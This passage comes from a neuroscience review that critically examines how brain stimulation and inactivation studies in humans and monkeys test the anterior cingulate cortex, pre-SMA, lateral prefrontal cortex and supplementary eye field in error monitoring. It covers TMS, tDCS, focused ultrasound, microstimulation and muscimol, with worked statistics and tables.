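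Experimenters use TMS in two ways. In *repetitive TMS before a task*, they typically give about one pulse a second for one to twenty minutes. This makes the cortex under the coil less excitable for several minutes, during which the participant does the task. The change lasts for many trials, so its timing does not show whether it affects the choice of a response, the detection of an error or the adjustment afterwards. In *timed TMS*, the pulses arrive at a chosen moment in each trial and can only affect what happens then or later.

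The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) is a poor target for transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). The induced current weakens steeply with distance, and an ordinary figure-of-eight coil mainly affects cortex within two or three centimetres of the scalp. The dorsal ACC lies deeper, beneath the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA), and a stronger pulse would disturb the pre-SMA even more. "Medial frontal TMS" therefore mostly stimulates the pre-SMA and its neighbours, although pulses also affect regions connected to the one under the coil. The pre-SMA may be the better target anyway, because the error signal appeared there before the ACC in the recordings from epilepsy patients.

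*Transcranial direct current stimulation* passes a steady current of one or two milliamps between two electrodes, usually for about 20 minutes. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it changes how readily they do. Placing the positive electrode, or anode, over the target is thought to raise excitability (*anodal* stimulation), and reversing the current is thought to lower it (*cathodal* stimulation). The location is imprecise because the electrodes are several centimetres across and the current spreads through the tissue between them, and the timing is imprecise because the stimulation lasts many minutes.

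Focused ultrasound can reach deep targets with more spatial precision than TMS or direct current, as *Neuromodulation Using Transcranial Focused Ultrasound on the Bilateral Medial Prefrontal Cortex* explains. In one monkey experiment, the effects of 40 seconds of ultrasound lasted for more than an hour after stimulation ended.

| Method | Where it acts | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive TMS before a task | Cortex near the scalp, within about a centimetre | For minutes after the last pulse |
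| Timed TMS | The same | From the moment of the pulse |
| Direct current | A broad region between the electrodes | Builds up over minutes and can last for hours |
| Focused ultrasound | A small target that can lie deep in the brain | During stimulation or for some time afterwards |

### Sham stimulation and control sites

A TMS pulse makes a loud click and causes a knock or twitch on the scalp. These sensations can distract people, and they evoke brain waves of their own. Comparing stimulation with no stimulation therefore cannot show that an effect came from stimulating the cortex directly.

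*Sham stimulation* reproduces the sensations without the intended effect on the brain. Direct current is fairly easy to fake, because people mostly feel a tingling when it starts. Balzus, Klawohn and colleagues (2022), in *Non-invasive brain stimulation modulates neural correlates of performance monitoring*, switched the sham current off after about 40 seconds, and participants could not tell which sessions were real. For ultrasound, *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers* describes a gel pad that absorbs the beam but preserves the sound and touch. A good sham rules out sensation and expectation as explanations for an effect. Expectation alone can change how well people think they performed, which matters if the experiment relies on them to report their errors.

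Sham stimulation can't show that the location matters, since real stimulation anywhere might make people more alert or more distracted. To rule this out, experimenters stimulate an *active control site*, often the vertex, at the top of the head. This control is imperfect because pulses over the frontal cortex are often more unpleasant than those at the vertex. For this reason, Masina, Vallesi and colleagues (2018), in *Possible Role of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Error Awareness*, kept their pulses 5 per cent below the strength needed to move the hand. A control site may also be involved in the task. The same researchers used the left lateral prefrontal cortex as a control for the right, but the only effect they found did not differ clearly between the two sides.

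### Slow pulses over the medial frontal cortex

The earliest of these TMS studies used slow pulses before the task. Rollnik, Schröder and colleagues (2004), in *Functional lesions and human action monitoring*, asked 11 healthy young people to do the flanker task and correct every error immediately. Before each three-minute recording, the participants received 0.9 pulses a second for a minute, about 54 in total, over the medial frontal cortex in one session and the lateral frontal cortex in another.

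Compared with no stimulation, the medial pulses led people to correct slightly fewer errors. They also made the error-related negativity (ERN) smaller and the error positivity (Pe) larger. The lateral pulses changed neither wave. The researchers also measured the *lateralised readiness potential*, the voltage difference between the two motor cortices that shows which hand the brain is preparing to use. It did not change reliably, so there was no sign that the pulses had disturbed the performer.

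The lateral site makes this result more convincing than a comparison with no stimulation alone would, because pulses there also click and tap the front of the head. But an experiment with 11 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. Finding no effect at the lateral site, or on the readiness potential, is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Rollnik and colleagues thought the smaller ERN was probably caused by stimulation reaching the ACC, but Masina, Tarantino and colleagues (2019), in *Repetitive TMS over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex modulates the error positivity*, doubt that the coil could have reached it. Stimulation of the pre-SMA is a good alternative explanation.

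### Pulses before the response

Medial frontal stimulation can also change which response a person makes. In *Subsecond changes in top down control exerted by human medial frontal cortex*, Taylor, Nobre and Rushworth (2007) stimulated the left medial frontal cortex on half the trials of a flanker task. They gave one pulse 100 milliseconds before the arrows appeared, one as they appeared and one 100 milliseconds afterwards. People made more errors, but only when the surrounding arrows were misleading and the correct response was with the right hand. Pulses at a control site further back had no such effect.

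On these misleading trials, the readiness potential shifted towards the wrong hand from about 180 milliseconds after the arrows appeared. The people with the largest shift also had the largest drop in performance. Taylor, Nobre and Rushworth conclude that the medial frontal cortex does not merely detect conflict but helps to resolve it by acting on the motor cortex. The effect appeared for only one hand, which supports this conclusion because a pure conflict monitor should respond to misleading arrows whichever hand is correct. If the pulses had simply weakened the right hand, performance should also have suffered somewhat when the arrows agreed.

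This is a problem for using medial frontal stimulation to study the monitor. If the pulses change how often people make errors, or what kind, the ERN may change as a result. Pulses that arrive after the key press avoid this problem on the current trial because they cannot have caused the error, but they can still affect later trials.

### Pulses after an error

Masina and colleagues (2018) timed pulses in this way over the lateral prefrontal cortex. People pressed a key when a colour word matched its ink, but had to withhold the press if the word and ink disagreed or the word was the same as the one before. If they noticed they had pressed by mistake, they pressed the space bar. In the first experiment, 20 people received pairs of pulses either 20 and 60 milliseconds after an error, around the time of the ERN, or 170 and 210 milliseconds after it, near the start of the Pe. Neither timing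 affected how many errors people noticed.

A later experiment, with different people and single pulses, did find an effect on awareness, but only for errors on mismatched words and regardless of the pulse's timing. The researchers describe this as partial evidence that the region contributes to error awareness. That seems a little generous, because they had chosen pairs of pulses for the first experiment in the hope of a larger effect, yet the single pulses worked instead. Since the timing made no difference, the result also doesn't show which stage of error processing the pulses disrupted.

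In 2019, Masina and colleagues returned to stimulation before the task. In each of three sessions, fifteen people received 1,200 pulses in 20 minutes over the left lateral prefrontal cortex, the right lateral prefrontal cortex or the vertex. After left-sided stimulation, the Pe was smaller, but the ERN, accuracy, post-error slowing and the share of errors that people reported did not change.

This is the reverse of the result in Maier and colleagues' patients, who had an abnormal early signal but a roughly normal Pe. Together, the two studies look like a double dissociation between the waves, but they used different tasks, and with 15 people, Masina and colleagues could have missed a moderate change in the ERN. The studies don't show a double dissociation between early error detection and awareness, because awareness never changed. Unreported errors made up less than 3 per cent of the trials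 on which Masina and colleagues' participants should have withheld a press, or fewer than six per session. The Pe, which researchers usually link to awareness, therefore shrank in people who still noticed nearly all their errors. Ullsperger and von Cramon's basal ganglia patients corrected their errors without a detectable Pe, which is another reason to doubt that awareness requires the full wave.

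### When the averages stay the same

Stimulation may also change how people use an error signal without changing the size of the signal or the average adjustment. *New perspectives on the neural processes underlying performance monitoring*, a preprint, describes an experiment in which 38 people received three pulses over the right lateral prefrontal cortex in the 200 milliseconds after a response. The pulses were meant to disturb the region that receives the error signal at the time the ACC should be sending it. People received real pulses in another condition as a control.

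The lateral pulses had no main effect on the ERN, post-error slowing or accuracy after errors, but they changed how the neural measures related to the behavioural ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a person slows by 20 milliseconds after a small ERN and 40 after a large one with control pulses, but by 30 after both with lateral pulses. The average slowing is the same, but the amount of slowing after each error no longer depends on the ERN. The monitor would be intact, and the controller would no longer be using its output in the usual way.

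This is a plausible role for the lateral prefrontal cortex, but a change in the relation between two measures is easier to find by chance than a change in one planned measure. Two neural and two behavioural measures give four relations to test. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant at the 5 per cent level about 19 per cent of the time. Pulses also interfere with the electrical recording. Taylor, Walsh and Eimer report that one pulse can blank it for up to 40 milliseconds, so three could hide up to 120 of the 200 milliseconds in which researchers want to measure the ERN. Newer amplifiers may recover faster.

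*Transcranial magnetic stimulation to dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affects conflict-induced behavioural adaptation* reports a more direct effect on the controller, using a card-sorting task. Without pulses, people adjusted their choices after a trial with conflicting rules. Pulses at either of two lateral prefrontal sites abolished this adjustment, but pulses at the vertex did not. Boschin and colleagues' patients with damage to the same part of the frontal lobe had also lost this adjustment.

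The analysis left out 7 of the 32 people because they did not show the adjustment to begin with. If the researchers chose the remaining 25 by their performance on trials without pulses, some of them would have qualified by luck, and their adjustment would tend to be smaller on any other set of trials. That alone could look like an effect of TMS. The vertex group is a good check on this because the researchers excluded people from it by the same rule, and its adjustment persisted despite the pulses.

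### Current in two directions

Stimulation that only impairs performance may be distracting people. Distraction is a much less likely explanation if one direction of current impairs monitoring and the other improves it. Robert Reinhart and Geoffrey Woodman tested both directions, with electrodes on the crown of the head and the cheek. Vanderbilt University's *Electric “thinking cap” controls learning speed* (2014) reports that each person had three sessions, with 20 minutes of anodal, cathodal or sham stimulation. Participants then learned by trial and error which button went with which colour, with less than a second for each response and an occasional signal not to respond.

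After anodal stimulation, the ERN was almost twice as large on average as after sham, and people then made fewer errors and learned faster. Cathodal stimulation had the opposite effects. The changes in behaviour were small: error rates changed by about 4 per cent and the adjustment after errors by about 20 milliseconds. The effects lasted nearly five hours, according to the part of the abstract reproduced in *Enhancing or lowering performance monitoring activity of our brains* (Bownds, 2014). The waves linked to perceiving the stimulus and preparing a response did not change, which counts against a general effect on the brain.

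Effects in both directions could still come from the current acting on the performer. Rarer errors evoke larger ERNs, so a current that only made people more or less accurate would produce the same pattern without affecting the monitor. The 4 per cent change in error rate seems too small to double the ERN, but it could explain part of the effect. Holding the error rate constant, as the stop-signal task does, would remove this problem.

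### A preregistered test of the cathodal effect

Balzus and colleagues tried to reproduce the cathodal half of this result with nearly the same electrodes and current, and they published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Their final sample was 28 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who tend to have a large ERN, and 28 matched healthy people. Everyone had one cathodal and one sham session, at least five days apart, each followed by 480 trials of the flanker task.

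The ERN was 0.86 microvolts smaller after cathodal stimulation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 1.70). This difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052), but became significant when the researchers adjusted for the overlapping P300. Behaviour did not change. Post-error slowing differed by 1 millisecond (confidence interval −9 to 11).

When planning their study, Balzus and colleagues put the effect on the ERN in Reinhart and Woodman's study at 0.91 standard deviations. Their own result corresponds to about 0.27. If the true effect is that small, an experiment would need about 110 people, each tested in both conditions, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Differences in the tasks and the timing may explain some of the gap. Balzus and colleagues' participants started about 14 minutes after the current ended, and another study found an effect on the ERN only after 30 minutes.

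The wave after correct responses also changed, which is a larger problem for the claim that the stimulation weakened monitoring. The correct-response negativity (CRN) was 0.65 microvolts smaller after cathodal stimulation. Averaged across patients and healthy people, the difference between errors and correct responses was 8.3 microvolts after sham and 8.2 after cathodal stimulation. The signal therefore distinguished errors from correct responses about as well as it did after sham.

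The Pe was 0.94 microvolts larger after cathodal stimulation. (The paper's list of highlights reverses the directions of the CRN and Pe changes.) All three changes are positive shifts of similar size. One slow positive shift after every response could therefore make the ERN and CRN smaller and the Pe larger without any change in error detection. The P300 is an obvious candidate for this shift, but adjusting for it did not remove the effects. Researchers could test for a general shift by also measuring the later positive wave on correct trials.

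Two of the other medial frontal studies also found a smaller ERN and a larger Pe, but a third did not. *The Modulation of Error Processing in the Medial Frontal Cortex* (Bellaïche, Asthana and colleagues, 2013) assigned 48 people to anodal, cathodal or sham current during a flanker task. Cathodal current reduced the Pe, and anodal current had no detectable effect on either wave. The electrodes were on the forehead and the back of the head, and the current was 1 milliamp instead of 1.5.

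| Stimulation | ERN | Pe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow TMS, medial frontal (Rollnik and colleagues) | Smaller | Larger | Slightly fewer corrected errors |
| Cathodal, crown and cheek (Reinhart and Woodman) | Smaller | Larger | More errors, slower learning |
| Cathodal, forehead and back of head (Bellaïche and colleagues) | No clear change | Smaller | No clear change |
| Cathodal, crown and cheek (Balzus and colleagues) | Slightly smaller | Larger | No clear change |

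Electrode position may explain the disagreement about the Pe. But Bellaïche and colleagues' result depends on a barely significant interaction (*p* = 0.049), so it could also be due to chance. Overall, stimulation near the pre-SMA probably reduces the ERN a little. The evidence that this makes people worse at detecting errors is much weaker.

### Making older people notice more errors

Direct current has also changed error awareness itself. Harty et al. (2014) ran four experiments with healthy people aged 65 to 86, who noticed only about half their errors. According to Masina and colleagues (2018), anodal current over the right lateral prefrontal cortex increased the share of errors that people reported in the first experiment and again in the fourth. This replication within the same paper makes the result more credible, though replication by an independent laboratory would be a stronger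 test.

Harty et al. used the Error Awareness Task, which scores awareness as the proportion of their errors that people signal. This score would also rise if the current only made people more willing to press the awareness button. Counting how often people signal correct responses as errors would help show whether it did.

Masina and colleagues raise two other objections. The front part of the lateral prefrontal cortex seems to serve attention and control, while the part behind it serves working memory, and direct current cannot target one without the other. The front part is also connected to the ACC, so the current may have acted through the ACC. They used timed pulses to control more precisely where and when they stimulated the brain. But they tested young adults, and pulses that disrupt activity are not simply the reverse of a current that raises excitability, so their mixed results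 do not refute the finding in older people.

### A disputed effect on confidence

Research on confidence judgements shows how much such results can depend on the analysis. Rounis and colleagues (2010) applied rapid bursts of magnetic pulses over the lateral prefrontal cortex on both sides, then asked people to identify faint shapes and rate how clearly they had seen each one. The researchers kept performance on the shapes constant, yet after stimulation the ratings were a poorer guide to which answers were right. The stimulation appeared to impair self-monitoring while leaving the ability to identify the shapes intact.

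Bor and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate the result and added an active control site. They compared separate groups in one experiment and the same people under different conditions in another. They excluded people whose ratings they considered unsuitable for the analysis, and neither experiment showed the impairment. When they included these people, a significant impairment appeared, which they regarded as an artefact.

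The problem is easiest to see in a simpler measure than the one they used. Let $H$ be the share of right answers that a person rates as clear, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that the person rates as clear. The sensitivity of the ratings is then

$$d = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion to the matching point on a normal curve. Suppose that someone rates 80 per cent of their right answers as clear, so $z(H) = 0.84$, and has given 20 wrong answers. If they rate two of these as clear, $d$ is 2.12. If they rate one as clear, it is 2.49. If they rate none as clear, $z(0)$ is minus infinity and the formula has no finite value. Analysts often replace the zero with half a response, which gives 2.80. Two ratings have then moved the score by almost 0.7, and a few such people can create or hide a difference between conditions.

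Excluding them is therefore reasonable, but it also shrinks the sample and may remove people who responded to the stimulation. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) argued that the exclusions had reduced the replication's statistical power without protecting it from false positives. Fixing the exclusion rule before collecting the data would at least stop researchers from choosing it based on the results. The claim that lateral prefrontal TMS impairs confidence judgements remains unproven. Even if it were true, it might not apply to slips in a task as easy as the flanker task, because it concerns confidence about faint shapes.

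### Ultrasound and the cingulate cortex

Focused ultrasound could test the ACC more directly, because the beam can reach it without stimulating the pre-SMA more strongly than the ACC on the way. Several recent experiments have targeted the ACC with it. *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* tested 26 people after ultrasound to the dorsal ACC, after sham, and after ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure involved in reward. Ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens changed how people learned from rewards, including how often they repeated a choice that had paid off. Electrodes implanted there affected the same aspects of behaviour, which is good evidence that the ultrasound had reached its target.

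Koutsoumpari, Algermissen and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*, used ultrasound to separate the dorsal ACC's role in learning from that of the anterior insula. Comparing two regions that might both matter is more informative than comparing one with sham stimulation, because it shows what each contributes. But learning from outcomes does not require people to detect an error without being told. The same is true of pain, which Clarke, Mugglestone and colleagues (2026) studied in 32 people in *Multi-focal ultrasound neuromodulation to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex*. They found no significant main effect on how intense the pain felt, although they report other changes in pain processing.

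The experiment closest to error monitoring is *Transcranial ultrasound stimulation of the medial frontal cortex transiently improves performance* (2026), which attributes the brief improvement to a change in how the brain monitors conflict. Better performance alone doesn't show this, because the medial frontal cortex also helps to choose the response. Taylor, Nobre and Rushworth's pulses changed performance through that role, and ultrasound could improve performance the same way. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound to human rIFG improves response inhibition*, ultrasound to a region on the side of the frontal lobe made people better at stopping a response, which also doesn't require a better error monitor. To separate monitoring from control of the response, researchers would also need to measure the monitor, for example through error reports, while holding the number of errors constant.

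Timed ultrasound would help further. Farboud, Kop and colleagues (2026) developed a precisely timed protocol for the human frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements, in *Rapid modulation of choice behavior by ultrasound*. A similar protocol could target the dorsal ACC just after a wrong key press, too late to affect the response. Stimulating another deep site with the same timing would control for the sound and for general effects of ultrasound.

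The dose may be harder to control than the timing. Kop, Mohammadjavadi and colleagues (2026), in *Dose-dependent ultrasound neuromodulation of the human brain*, tested 24 people. They aimed ultrasound at a part of the thalamus that relays visual signals and used a brain scanner to measure how far the beam displaced the tissue. People with more displacement had larger changes in brain activity, both at the target and in the visual cortex it supplies. The intensity predicted for each person by computer simulation was not significantly related to the displacement or the response. If researchers target the ACC with a dose set by simulation alone and find no effect on error monitoring, the ACC may be unnecessary for it, or the beam may have barely moved the tissue.

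## Microstimulation and inactivation in monkeys

Researchers who stimulate the brain through the human skull can't be sure which neurons they affect. In monkeys, they can lower an electrode into the tissue, record what the neurons there signal, and then pass a current or inject a drug at the same place. In 2006, Veit Stuphorn and Jeffrey Schall used this approach to test whether a region that registers errors can also change behaviour. They stimulated the supplementary eye field (SEF), where Schall's laboratory had already found neurons that fire after errors.

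### Slower eye movements and better stopping

*How does the brain control impulsive behavior?* (Vanderbilt University, 2006) reports that weak current in the supplementary eye field (SEF) delayed monkeys' eye movements during the stop-signal task and made them better at keeping their eyes still when the stop signal appeared. But when the task contained no stop signals, stimulation made the monkeys respond much faster.

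The delay could explain the better stopping on its own. In the race model, a monkey fails to stop if it launches the saccade before it can cancel it. If the current delays launching by $\Delta$, then

$$P(\text{error}\mid d) = P(T_{\text{go}} + \Delta < d + T_{\text{stop}}).$$

Suppose a monkey fails on half of the stop trials and its saccade times have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds (both numbers are invented). If the current delays saccades by 20 milliseconds, the monkey fails on only about 34 per cent of stop trials, even though it cancels no faster. The current may therefore have made the monkeys more cautious without making them better at reacting to the stop signal. Estimating $T_{\text{stop}}$ with and without the current would show whether cancelling also improved.

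The results without stop signals show that the current did not simply weaken eye movements, which would have slowed them in both versions of the task. Schall proposed that the influence of the brain's executive system depends on context, which is why people are sometimes careful and sometimes careless.

Chapman and Corneil (2014), in *Short-duration stimulation of the supplementary eye fields perturbs anti-saccade performance*, interpret the delay differently. They suggest that the current disrupts whatever network the task engages, and disrupts it more when the SEF is more involved. In their experiment, two monkeys looked towards a cue on some trials and away from it on others. The researchers passed 30 milliseconds of current at 52 sites. When the current came after the cue, the monkeys were slower to look away and more often looked at the cue by mistake. On trials where they were supposed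 to look at the cue, their error rate fell slightly.

SEF stimulation therefore helps on tasks that reward waiting but can worsen performance on tasks that require the monkey to resist a cue, so it doesn't improve self-control in general. The current also made the monkeys more likely to look at the cue whether or not they were supposed to, which suggests a bias. Chapman and Corneil used a much stronger and shorter current than Stuphorn and Schall, so the comparison between the two studies is imperfect.

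### Influence and natural function

Stuphorn and Schall showed that activity in the SEF can influence eye movements, but not that the region's natural error signal does. The stimulating current delayed the eye movement, so it must have acted before the movement began. The error neurons fire only after a mistaken movement, so their signal cannot delay it.

The SEF's conflict neurons also fire too late to help cancel a saccade. In *Functional architecture of executive control and associated event-related potentials in macaques*, Sajad, Errington and Schall (2022) recorded 75 neurons that fired more when a monkey had successfully cancelled a saccade. In 71 of them, the extra firing began only after cancelling was complete, and the average delay was about 90 milliseconds. The monkeys responded more slowly on trials after a successful stop, but Sajad and colleagues concluded that these neurons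 do not produce the slowing, because the firing of only 7 of the 75 varied with response time.

Other stimulation results could mislead in the same way. Recordings from the stop-signal task suggest that the SEF does not directly start eye movements. Yet a strong 200-millisecond current applied there reliably makes the eyes move, and Chapman and Corneil used this effect to locate the region. The current presumably reaches the areas that do start eye movements through the SEF's connections. Someone who had only stimulated the SEF might conclude that it normally starts eye movements itself.

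If stimulating a brain area delays saccades, that doesn't show that the area monitors performance. The frontal eye field helps carry out this task, because its neurons change their firing early enough to launch or cancel a saccade. *Suppression of Task-Related Saccades by Electrical Stimulation* (1997) found that weak current there delayed saccades at 30 of 77 sites. The effect of stimulation can also depend on the saccade's direction, so averaging across directions could hide it. *The effects of microstimulation of the dorsomedial frontal cortex on saccade latency* (Yang, Heinen and Missal, 2008) found that current near the supplementary eye field (SEF) delayed saccades towards the stimulated side of the brain and sped up those towards the other side.

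To test the natural function of the error signal, an experimenter could silence the SEF just after an error and see whether the monkey's usual adjustment on the next trial disappears. A useful second test would be to pass current through the SEF just after a correct response. If error neurons normally cause the adjustment, the extra activity might produce one that the monkey doesn't need. In language models too, influence doesn't establish natural function, because steering can change an answer through a direction that the model doesn't normally use for that purpose.

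### Current in the anterior cingulate cortex during learning

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning is causally supported by Anterior Cingulate Cortex and Striatum* (Treuting, Banaie Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested in two monkeys whether the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) helps them adapt their choices. On each trial, a monkey saw three objects and chose one by looking at it for 0.7 seconds. Choosing the object with a particular feature, such as a striped pattern, earned tokens that the monkey could exchange for a drink. Any other choice lost it tokens. The monkeys had to discover the rewarded feature by trial and error, and it changed after 30 to 50 trials. In the hardest version, the objects differed in three respects, such as shape, arms and pattern.

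The current started 0.3 seconds after the monkey's gaze settled on the chosen object and lasted 0.3 seconds, so it ended before the monkey had completed the choice or learned the outcome. The researchers stimulated only on correct choices in some sessions and only on wrong ones in others. Each session alternated between blocks with and without current. They used the striatum, a part of the basal ganglia that receives input from the ACC, as a comparison site.

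The table shows the average number of trials each monkey needed to learn the rule in the hardest version.

| Site and monkey | No current | Current on correct choices | Current on wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC, monkey F | 20.2 | 23.3 | 19.3 |
| ACC, monkey I | 15.0 | 23.2 | 17.3 |
| Striatum, monkey F | 19.9 | 13.9 | 15.9 |
| Striatum, monkey I | 18.9 | 15.7 | 16.8 |

Stimulating the ACC during correct choices slowed learning in both monkeys, though the effect was barely significant in monkey F (*p* = 0.045). Stimulation had no consistent effect in the easier versions of the task, and it did not change how quickly the monkeys responded or how well they did once they had learned the rule. Stimulating the striatum did not slow learning, so the ACC effect is unlikely to come from distraction. The evidence that striatal stimulation improves learning is weaker. The improvement was significant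 only in monkey F, again narrowly, and monkey I had as many sessions with significantly worse learning as with significantly better learning.

Treuting and colleagues conclude that the ACC monitors errors and uncertain outcomes, and that monkeys use this information to decide when to try something else. Some details fit this conclusion. During ACC stimulation, the monkeys were less likely to keep choosing correctly after three correct choices in a row. In separate recordings from monkey F, more ACC sites were active before wrong choices than before correct ones. The current may therefore have acted as a false error signal that drove the monkeys away from the correct object.

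But Treuting and colleagues note that monkeys with large ACC lesions also have trouble sticking with a rewarded choice. Adding a false error signal or removing a useful one could therefore produce this behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show which of these the current did.

The researchers also fitted a learning model to the choices and found that stimulation changed similar parameters in opposite directions at the two sites. For this, they used ACC sessions in which learning had worsened and striatum sessions in which it had improved. This selection makes opposite results likely, so the model adds little evidence that the two regions have opposite effects.

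### Ultrasound and the loss of tokens

An earlier study from the same laboratory, *Anterior cingulate cortex causally supports flexible learning* (Banaie Boroujeni, Sigona and colleagues, 2022), used ultrasound in a similar task. It compared blocks in which two monkeys could only gain tokens with blocks in which they could also lose them. After the first six blocks of a session, the researchers applied ultrasound to the ACC or the striatum for 40 seconds on each side of the brain. Other sessions had sham stimulation. Each monkey had 12 sessions in each condition.

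ACC ultrasound slowed learning in blocks where the monkeys could lose tokens, but not in blocks without losses, even when the objects differed in three respects. In the blocks with possible losses, the monkeys needed 14.7 trials to learn the rule, compared with 10.7 before the ultrasound. They also looked at the objects for longer before choosing, and their accuracy after learning fell from 88 to 84.5 per cent. They did worse after losing a token, particularly if they had lost several in the last few trials. Neither striatal ultrasound nor sham stimulation had these effects.

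A correct choice earned three tokens in blocks without losses but only two in blocks with losses. The monkeys may therefore have learned more slowly in the blocks with losses because the rewards were smaller, rather than because they risked losing tokens. The effect of recent losses makes this less likely, but a block with two tokens per correct choice and no losses would have tested it directly.

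The two studies also found impairments after different outcomes. After ultrasound, the monkeys had trouble adjusting to losses. In Treuting and colleagues' experiment, current applied to the ACC mainly impaired performance after gains and had no clear effect after losses. Timing may explain the difference, because the current acted briefly during each choice, whereas the ultrasound effects lasted up to two hours. Banaie Boroujeni and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how this kind of ultrasound changes neurons in a living brain. The region affected by the ultrasound was about 40 millimetres tall and 6 wide, so it probably included tissue above and below the ACC.

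Both experiments provide good evidence that the ACC contributes to learning from outcomes. They provide little evidence about error monitoring, because tokens, sounds and coloured halos showed the monkeys whether they had been right.

### What a pulse does to neurons

The electrode's tip has a known location, but the affected neurons may lie elsewhere. A common estimate of the distance at which a single pulse directly activates neurons is

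$$r = \sqrt{I/K},$$

where $I$ is the current and $K$ measures how much current it takes to excite the tissue. *Mapping Horizontal Spread of Activity in Monkey Motor Cortex* gives an average $K$ of 1,292 microamps per square millimetre. Treuting and colleagues' current of 50 microamps would therefore directly activate neurons within about 0.2 millimetres. But activity then spreads along the branches of their axons, the fibres that carry signals to other neurons, and can reach 3 or 4 millimetres. In a monkey's frontal cortex, that is far enough to reach a neighbouring region.

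The current also excites axons that end near the electrode or only pass by it. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* (2023) explains that signals can travel both backwards along such an axon to a distant cell and forwards to the cells it contacts. High-frequency trains of pulses are especially likely to activate further neurons this way. If an axon running from another area to the striatum passed an electrode in the ACC, stimulation could change learning without involving any ACC neuron. Moving the electrode slightly and repeating the test would help locate the effect, but it wouldn't rule out a bundle of fibres running through the whole region as the cause.

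The firing that a pulse produces is also unnatural. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of three monkeys while delivering single pulses of 5 to 50 microamps. The pulses made neurons fire within about 12 milliseconds and then usually suppressed their firing for up to 150 milliseconds. Treuting and colleagues delivered a pulse every 5 milliseconds, so most of their pulses would have arrived while earlier ones might still have been suppressing activity. They argue that trains like theirs excite the tissue overall. But because a single pulse can also suppress firing, we can't assume that microstimulation strengthens a region's normal signal.

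Even if stimulation only excited neurons, it would not reproduce an error signal, because error neurons in the SEF lie among neurons that respond to reward or conflict. Sajad and colleagues found 75 conflict neurons, and 65 of them did not respond when the monkey failed to stop. A current that activates all these neurons together would produce a combination of signals that may never occur naturally, and it could change behaviour strongly without showing what any one group normally does.

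### Silencing the regions that judge memory

Inactivation avoids some of these problems. *Muscimol*, a drug that activates the brain's own inhibitory receptors, silences nearby neurons for several hours and largely spares passing fibres. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017) used it in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, which gives the clearest example of damage to a monitor. Their monkeys became worse at judging their own memories, but the memories did not measurably change.

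On each trial, a monkey saw four pictures, one after another. A few seconds later, it saw another picture next to a symbol that meant "not seen". The correct response was to move a joystick towards the picture if it had been among the four and towards the symbol if not. The monkey got no feedback. At least four and a half seconds later, it placed a high or low bet on its answer, and only then received juice.

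| Answer and bet | Monkey E | Monkey O |
|---|---|---|
| Right, high bet | 0.8 ml | 1.1 ml |
| Wrong, high bet | None, and a 10-second wait | None, and a 10-second wait |
| Right, low bet | 0.6 ml | 0.6 ml |
| Wrong, low bet | 0.5 ml | 0.4 ml |

If $p$ is the chance that the answer was right, a high bet gave monkey E an average of $0.8p$ millilitres of juice and a low bet gave $0.5 + 0.1p$. The high bet therefore gave more on average when $p$ was above about 0.71 for monkey E, and above about 0.44 for monkey O. The researchers had adjusted the rewards during training until each monkey chose the two bets about equally often.

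They measured how well the bets matched the answers with the *phi coefficient*:

$$\Phi = \frac{n_{RH}\,n_{WL} - n_{RL}\,n_{WH}}{\sqrt{n_R\,n_W\,n_H\,n_L}},$$

where $R$ and $W$ stand for right and wrong answers, and $H$ and $L$ for high and low bets. Suppose a monkey answers 40 of 60 trials correctly, and bets high on 28 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Then $\Phi$ is 0.38. If it instead bets high on 23 right answers and 11 wrong ones, $\Phi$ is only 0.02. The monkey's memory is as good as before, and it still places 34 high bets, but the bets are now almost unrelated to whether it was right.

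Brain scans had identified two candidate regions. An upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex, in or near area 9, was more active before high bets when the monkey recognised one of the first three pictures. The front part of the SEF was more active before high bets when the monkey recognised the last picture. The researchers injected muscimol into one region at a time, on both sides of the brain, and compared the monkeys' performance before and after, in nine sessions per region.

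Silencing area 9 made bets about the first three pictures less accurate (*p* = 0.001), but not bets about the last picture. Silencing the front of the SEF made only bets about the last picture less accurate (*p* = 0.046). The difference between the two patterns was significant (*p* = 0.007). Salt water injected at the same places had no such effects, and muscimol did not significantly change how well the monkeys recognised any of the pictures.

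This double dissociation between older and newer memories rules out several trivial explanations. If muscimol had made the monkeys forget what the bets meant or care less about juice, all their bets should have become less accurate. The monkeys also made many recognition errors without the drug, so their recognition had room to get worse. Maier and colleagues' patients, by contrast, reported their errors so well that a mild deficit could have gone unnoticed.

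The experiment shows only a single dissociation between memory and confidence, because neither injection impaired recognition while sparing the bets. With nine sessions per region, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in recognition of about 1.1 standard deviations, so a small loss of memory remains possible.

The SEF result is weaker than the area 9 result. The monkeys typically did 60 trials after each injection, and half of these tested a picture they had seen. If all four positions were equally common, only seven or eight trials per session tested the last picture. Monkey E's score for that picture also fell by 0.20 over the same interval on days without an injection. The researchers subtracted such changes, and their main result held without the subtraction. But comparing only the scores before and after an injection would have exaggerated the drug's effect, much as practice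 may have exaggerated the effect of cingulotomy on conflict adaptation.

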